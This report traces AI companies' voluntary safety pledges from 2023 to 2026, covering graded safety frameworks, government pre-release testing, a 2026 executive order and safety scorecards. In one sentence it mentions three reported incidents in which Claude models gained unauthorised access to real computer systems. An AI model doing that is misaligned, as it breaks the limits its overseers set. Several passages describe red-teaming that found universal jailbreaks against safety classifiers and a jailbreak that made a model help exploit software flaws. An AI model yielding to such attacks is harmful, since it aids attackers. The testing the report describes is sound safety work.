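| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
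| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Six frameworks have all three, and those six also have all nine elements. So 60% of the signatories published a framework, but only 30% published one with all the core elements they had promised. Three of the six companies that did so (G42, Meta and Microsoft) had no framework before Seoul.

A "yes" from METR means that a framework includes the element, even if the wording is weak. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, also graded the wording, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored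 each group first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

The median score was 18%, measured against a deliberately high standard that no AI company meets and that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A company that had copied the best existing wording on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything.

The three companies with frameworks before Seoul scored 29% on average, compared with 16% for the other nine. The gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, since Google DeepMind scored below both Meta and G42. Stelling and colleagues attribute DeepMind's low score to its discretionary phrasing, which is consistent with the earlier complaint about "aim". G42's third place warrants a little caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

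Several of the findings bear directly on the Seoul text:

- **Explaining the thresholds.** No company described how it had decided how much risk to accept, and hardly any mentioned outside input, although the text calls for both an explanation of the thresholds and input from trusted actors.
- **Intolerable risk.** xAI set its line for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company said how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.
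- **Stopping.** No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe. On Meta's wording, a rival's equally dangerous model could be a reason to carry on.

Anthropic changed its policy on this last point. In 2023 it wrote that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because other companies had dangerous models. The May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues graded, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released something comparable without such safeguards. Later changes to the company's pause pledge went further.

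These grades go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five more versions of Anthropic's policy after the one Stelling and colleagues scored, and Google DeepMind (2025) has since added a new tier of capability levels to its framework.

### Did the frameworks change testing?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all run dangerous-capability evaluations before they published their frameworks. The frameworks could still make testing more regular. Semafor described testing across the industry in May 2024 as rather ad hoc, with red teams spending weeks or months trying out prompts. A fixed schedule would improve on that, but few companies adopted one. Although METR found that nine frameworks addressed the timing of tests, Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for how often they promised to test. Only Anthropic got full marks, and its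 schedule dates from 2023.

Among the newer frameworks, Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not the risk of models copying themselves. Meta had confirmed in July 2024, seven months before publishing the framework, that it did not test for this ability, so the framework did not change Meta's approach to this risk. Amazon's framework covers automated AI research as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But Amazon had described red-teaming for weapons risks a few weeks before the deadline, so at least part of that work predates the framework.

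xAI provides the clearest case of a framework that failed to govern a release. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds, a promise to share evaluation results and a commitment to let external red teams test its safeguards. In July it released its model Grok 4 without a system card. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out and said only that xAI "may" give outside red teams access to fuller versions of its publications. A draft is not a binding policy, and xAI may have had safeguards that it did not describe. But the company had promised at Seoul to explain such changes, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them.

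No published grading settles the question for the other companies, because the graders read the policies but did not check the testing. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed criteria that roughly follow the three parts of the Seoul text, but did not apply them to any company. One criterion is how likely a company is to comply with its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores could underrate a company that tests well but writes little, or overrate one that does the reverse. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. That could explain why G42 scored 38% on governance while Google DeepMind scored 12%.

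This evidence suggests that the Seoul pledge changed what companies wrote more than how they tested. Seven companies now have a framework that outsiders can judge them against, and most probably would not have had one by early 2025 without the pledge. No comparable list exists of tests that companies began to run because of their frameworks.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed their own pledge. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as Zhipu AI and the two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments later. An industry alliance organised the pledge under the guidance of China's industry ministry, so it has more official weight than "industry self-regulation" suggests.

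The six promises in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) are to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure infrastructure, be open about models' capabilities and limits, and do safety research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. They do on red-teaming and transparency, where some of the wording is identical. But Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the Seoul text is mainly about red lines and what companies will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese text has companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" but contains no promise to stop. It therefore repeats the part of the Seoul text that codified existing practice and omits most of what was new.

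Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it would not overregulate AI. The Chinese text does go further than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure security. It also includes a line on safety measures for open-source models, which matters because several signatories release their models' weights.

It is harder to establish how much of this the Chinese companies already did, since nobody scored them as the Leverhulme researchers scored the Western ones. The text calls for companies to prioritize testing how reliably large models reason and how well they perform in areas such as education, finance and law, which a company would do anyway to sell them. It also calls for encrypting customers' data, which is ordinary business practice. Red-teaming before every release or update could have been a bigger step for some companies. Singer mentions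 an earlier DeepSeek model that users could easily jailbreak and that reportedly gave one of them a recipe for methamphetamine. This suggests weak safeguards but doesn't prove that DeepSeek had done no testing.

Singer also gives a reason to take the pledge seriously despite its modest content. Recommendations and an industry pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the main effect of the 2024 pledge will have been to provide a basis for binding rules.

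### New Delhi, February 2026

The next set of company commitments no longer covered severe risks. The Indian government announced these two voluntary promises on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

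The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, and to improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "safety commitments", but the usage data mainly serves an economic purpose. India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. TIME observed that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks. They did not renew the Seoul pledge, and they did not cover the signatories that had still not published a framework.

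Two of the leading companies were already doing what the usage promise describes. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude in its Economic Index since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. For them the promise formalizes existing practice, though it could be new for Cohere or the Indian start-ups. Evaluation in many languages was not new either. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on exam questions in 26 languages before its launch in 2023, but had designed and tested the model's safeguards mostly in English. If companies apply the second promise to safety tests as well as ability tests, it would address a weakness that OpenAI had pointed out three years earlier.

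## Government testing before release, 2023 to 2026

Under the White House and Seoul commitments, each company chose its own testers and decided what to do about the results. A company that pledges to give a government access agrees to let people it did not hire test an unreleased model. This pledge is the least likely to have only formalized existing practice, since no public body had a standing role in testing models before 2023. Outside experts had tested GPT-4, but OpenAI had picked them.

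The idea slightly predates the White House commitments of July 2023. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The three companies had therefore accepted the principle before the July signing, but as a promise to a government rather than an existing practice.

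### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak returned to the subject at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where he announced that governments and companies would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The document behind the announcement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more cautious. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed it, along with nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (the document also lists Google DeepMind separately), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

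The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, which the leading companies were already doing. Governments accepted an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models before and after release, and planned to build their own ability to test. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. But no company promised to hand over a model, give a set number of days' notice, or wait for the results before release.

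In its press release, the UK government presented the statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe. That fairly describes what the governments intended, but the statement gave companies almost no new duties. It also tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries". An American company could take that to mean the UK had no particular claim to see its models, although the statement left governments free to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere.

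### The dispute of spring 2024

Six months later, in May 2024, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the UK institute before releasing them. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute access before a release.

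Critics accused the companies of breaking their word, but the published text contained no promise they could have broken. They may have promised more in private, as Sunak's speech suggested, but nobody has published such an agreement. The dispute matters little for measuring the statement's effect, because either the companies had agreed to nothing specific or three of them had not yet done what they agreed to.

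Access then seems to have improved. The UK institute tested sixteen models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). It had no statutory powers, and officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". They still wanted legislation to make it easier to work with more companies. The total doesn't show how many of the models the institute had access to before release, which was the point in dispute.

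Outsiders still can't tell whether all the leading developers give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had done so for Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public therefore learns about a company's cooperation mainly when the company discloses it.

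### The American agreements of August 2024

The US agreements were more specific about who would give access, to whom and when. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under them, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were still not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

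Fear of regulation may have contributed to the agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed them amid a growing push for rules on catastrophic risks, including a controversial bill in California. A company that expects a state law has a reason to show that voluntary testing works. But Google and Meta faced the same bill and announced no such agreement that year, so the threat of regulation can't be the whole explanation.

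The US and UK institutes first tested a Claude model together that autumn, when they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), published in November, found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The report does not mention any change to the release as a result. Like the White House commitments, the agreements provided for testing but did not specify what should happen in response to the findings.

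### What government testers changed

The best evidence that government testing changed a product comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the UK body had also changed its name, to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

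Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which are programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. They did this on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave the testers:

- versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on the first and refine it against the last
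- internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak
- the classifiers' scores in real time, so that testers could see how close an attack had come to succeeding

The testers found several ways around the safeguards, including universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden answers. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually, but in one case it restructured its safeguards because it judged that a patch would leave the same kind of weakness open to other attacks.

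This goes well beyond the limited access that ARC had to GPT-4. On this evidence, government access at Anthropic changed earlier practice. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and a company is unlikely to publish the tests that went badly or that it ignored. Skilled private testers with the same access might also have found many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic would reply that governments bring expertise in intelligence, cybersecurity and other areas of national security that private testers often lack.

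A year after the American agreements, companies seemed to prefer cooperating on government testing to making broader promises. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies, while civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its earlier commitments. Testing agreements suit companies in that officials usually keep the results private, whereas a pledge to publish test results gives critics something to check.

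### CAISI and the agreements of May 2026

The testing arrangements continued after the change of administration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

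Developers often gave models to CAISI with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part.

The new agreements extended government testing before release beyond the two companies that had accepted it in 2024. This was a small change for Google DeepMind, which had been giving the UK institute early access for about two years. It was probably a larger change for xAI, which had endorsed the Bletchley statement but released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card. Amazon and Meta were not part of the announcement.

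The timing suggests that something other than the 2023 pledges prompted the expansion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The White House commitments to work with governments on such risks were by then almost three years old, but three of the largest developers signed with the US government only in the month after the announcement.

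### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. It would work as follows:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
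2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, for instance to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. A company that planned to give partners a model on 1 October could give it to the government as early as 1 September, even if the public release was not until December. Because the wording is "up to" 30 days, giving the government the model one day before partners would also fit.

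Much of this already existed in some form.

| Part of the order | What companies already did | What the order added |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 | A period of up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Testing for dangerous cyber abilities | Companies ran such tests, and CAISI tested for national security risks | A classified benchmark, and an NSA decision on which models it covers |
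| Early release to trusted partners | Anthropic and OpenAI had their own programmes, called Project Glasswing and Daybreak | A government say in who the partners are |

The length of the access period was the most contested item. A draft of the order from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The final order set the period at 30 days, about twice what those officials wanted. This is modest evidence that the order asked for more than companies would have volunteered, though a company that asks for 14 days may be prepared to accept more.

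In other respects, the order is narrower than earlier pledges. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 White House commitments also covered biological weapons, self-replication and bias. The order also gave CAISI a smaller role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that officials wanted traditional security agencies to take charge, and that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the order.

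At least one company offered more than the order describes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, help from its staff, and computing power for their research. It also promised to warn officials of serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on misuse before publication. Anthropic wrote that these commitments reflected both new proposals and nearly two years of earlier work with the government, but did not say which were new. It had also worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so the similarity between the order and Anthropic's practice partly reflects the company's involvement.

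### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By the time Anthropic made those promises, the government had shown that it could give orders as well as make requests. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

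Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that the method gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The Center for AI Safety gives the counterargument that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the government had a reason to step in if users could easily get past them.

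Both arguments depend on how much the jailbreak enabled. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they require and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first. But nobody had agreed on such a scale in June, and the government has never published its letter, so outsiders can't tell what standard it applied.

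The episode also shows the limits of testing before release. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government forced the model off the market over a narrower jailbreak. Companies had agreed to let officials test their models, but no agreement specified which findings would justify stopping a release, so even a company that cooperated fully could not be sure whether officials would let its model stay on the market.

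Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and agencies in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, the government tried a voluntary arrangement before issuing the order, and it failed.

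### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI made its next release, GPT-5.6, available only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". In the history of these commitments, companies have very rarely said what they would otherwise have done. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, includes both statements.

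Altman's plan is a baseline, so the effect of the request is unusually clear. It narrowed the launch and delayed it by at least twelve days. But the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models, so the effect can't be credited to a voluntary pledge alone. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe this kind of access process "should become the long-term default".

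The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The legal publication Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one by order without a basis in existing law. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but the same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), found that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

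The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. That is close to the truth about the choice companies faced in July 2026, since a company that refused a request risked an order like the one Anthropic received. It is somewhat too strong as a legal description, because no rule requires a company to wait for permission.

### What the secrecy hides

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It did invite AI companies, whose conduct the framework is meant to shape, to review the document, SiliconANGLE reported in *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

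Efforts to obtain the framework's text have produced very little. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

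Governments have a reasonable case for keeping part of the testing secret. If the government published its benchmark of cyber abilities, developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which weaknesses most worried officials. But neither risk explains why the public can't know which companies take part, how many days of access they give or what happens after a bad result.

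Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework codifies the May 2026 agreements or requires more. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies in 2024 because the White House commitments were public, but a similar scorecard for the framework is impossible. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American arrangement could weaken the British one, and total government testing might not rise.

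### Private examiners inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two companies gave private evaluators more access than any published government pledge had called for. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Before the announcement, METR had reviewed the company's own report on the risks of its models.

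OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms let the evaluators publish, which is an important advantage for the public over the government agreements. They are weaker in that a company that dislikes what METR writes can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR, unlike the government, has no export controls to use as leverage.

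One explanation is that outside testing was growing anyway. METR's predecessor had tested both GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023, before any of the pledges, and testers and developers have had more than three years to learn how to work together. Anthropic also had its own reason to seek outside scrutiny. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned to work with METR on an independent review, according to a notice on Anthropic's website.

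Alternatively, the companies may have been preparing for the law. The Center for AI Safety reported that in June two members of Congress had released a draft bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Other bills followed that summer, and state and European rules were already coming. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also resembles what policymakers were proposing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. A company that already has examiners on terms it negotiated is well placed to argue that the law should adopt those terms.

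Both explanations are probably right, but two announcements within about a month of each other are too little evidence to show how much each contributed. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with METR for a long time, so they would likely have allowed some private testing in 2026 without any pledge or bill. The expectation of regulation better explains why access became so much deeper and why both companies announced it that autumn. The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 explain little of the change, because they covered outside testing but not the examiners' freedom to publish.

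This also changes the baseline for government testing. If CAISI stopped work, capable outsiders would still examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so at those two companies the government now mainly adds classified expertise and the power to act on what it finds. Neither private arrangement covers Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, so the May 2026 agreements may make a larger difference there.

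## What company safety scorecards show, 2023 to 2026

Governments publish little of what they find when they test models, so outsiders rely mostly on scorecards to judge whether companies have become more careful. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once, so their results cannot show change. Four other projects have repeated or updated their ratings.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since November 2024. A panel of outside experts grades each company's safety practices from A+ to F. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023, scores companies out of 100 only on what they disclose, such as the size of the training data, the risks they tested for before release and the outsiders who tested the model.

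The other two scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, whose researchers graded the twelve safety frameworks, also publishes ratings of them, last updated in July 2026. Comparing its ratings of an old and a new version of a framework would show whether the policy had become stricter, but not whether the company tested more. AI Lab Watch is Zach Stein-Perlman's assessment of how companies try to prevent catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he last updated it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026.

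The scorecards also draw on one another. The institute takes its criteria for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. The institute's panel does its own grading, but the Index and SaferAI both put Anthropic's framework first, and those two rankings are not fully independent.

### How the July 2026 Index works

The latest edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Risk assessment bears most directly on the pledges to test. Its indicators are:

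- dangerous-capability evaluations
- how openly the company describes its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities in those evaluations
- human uplift trials, which are experiments on whether people do a harmful task better with the model's help
- independent review of the company's evaluations
- external testing before release
- bug bounties

The grading has three steps:

1. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from its own documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. They stopped on 3 June 2026, by which time Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had answered the survey.
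2. Seven reviewers read the evidence and give each company one letter grade per domain. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and decides how much weight each indicator deserves.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

The six domains count equally, so a company that went from an F to an A in risk assessment alone would gain only 0.67 points overall. Because this makes the overall score a poor guide to testing, the table gives the risk-assessment grades separately. The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

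| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) | C- | C+ |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) | Not graded | F |
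| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F |

### What changed in testing

Risk assessment has the same six indicators in both July editions, so it is the best domain for comparing the two years. Of the seven companies graded both times, four improved and none got worse.

xAI is among the four, although its overall score almost halved. Its grade for information sharing fell from C+ to D, for governance from C- to F and for current harms from D+ to F. The institute had meanwhile added an indicator on serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI for reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI also left the survey unanswered, for the first time since the first edition. So the fall of 0.58 points is no evidence that xAI tested less. One reviewer did find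 "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

The reviewers' remarks are more informative than the letter grades. In July 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. A year later, the panel found that Meta had carried out more evaluations, internal and external. Meta had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and published its safety framework in February 2025, so the framework is the more likely influence. But American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, and nothing in the Index favors one explanation over another.

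Anthropic's grade stayed at C+, but its testing for biological risk may have become weaker. In 2025 the institute credited it with the only trials that used human participants to measure this risk. In 2026 the panel found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review. Anthropic may have run them on other models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned concerning results from such trials.

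The panel also found weaknesses in external testing at the leading companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed when external testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. This did not violate the White House commitments, which did not require external testing to finish before internal use.

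One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had no independent audit, though METR (2026) had published an external review of one of Anthropic's risk reports that March. The reviewer may have missed the review or wanted something closer to a formal audit. The letter grade depends on what each expert counts as independent.

### Why small movements mean little

Between the two July editions, the institute dropped two indicators and added six, all outside risk assessment. It also kept four of the six reviewers from 2025 and added three new ones for 2026.

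Replacing one reviewer can noticeably change a company's score. Suppose seven people grade a company in every domain. Six of them average 2.2 and the seventh, who is stricter, averages 1.2, so the company scores 2.06. If the next panel replaces the strict reviewer with someone who also averages 2.2, the score rises to 2.2 without any change by the company. That gain of 0.14 is seven times Anthropic's rise and close to OpenAI's 0.18. In practice, fewer than seven people may grade a domain, which gives each of them more influence.

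DeepSeek's grade rose from an F in July 2025 to a D that December, then fell back to an F in July 2026. A D requires at least 1.0 on the institute's scale, so if the boundaries stayed the same, DeepSeek's score rose by more than 0.6 points and then fell by more than 0.5. These swings are about twice as large as any July-to-July change at the four highest-ranked companies. Changes in the panel or criteria are a more likely cause than the company overhauling its safety practices and then undoing the work.

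The ranking of the leaders is more reliable than small changes in their scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places in both July editions of the Index, and all three are far ahead of companies such as DeepSeek. A gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points does not establish that any of them became safer.

An average grade can also rise while a company withdraws a promise, so anyone interested in one clause of a pledge has to check that clause directly. The 2026 panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause pledges, yet all four had a better grade for safety frameworks than in 2025. Fuller descriptions of risks and procedures apparently outweighed the weaker pledges.

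### The fall in the Transparency Index

Stanford's series looks more dramatic.

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports they submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

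The exact average for 2025 is 40.69, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They interpret the 17-point fall as a reversal of earlier progress. However, this edition was the first to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them stricter, according to the project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, also asks readers in an article to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the two averages.

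The new criteria explain only part of the fall, because the list of companies also changed. DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were new. The other nine companies average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. This estimate is rough because it doesn't account for the five companies that took part in 2024 but dropped out of the 2025 edition.

The other half, about nine points, comes from a mix of stricter criteria, less cooperation and some real loss of openness. Stanford did not score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators, so nobody can separate these causes exactly. Scores fell for seven of the nine returning companies. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, rose considerably under the same criteria. Stricter indicators could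 affect some companies more than others, but they probably would not produce such a wide spread on their own.

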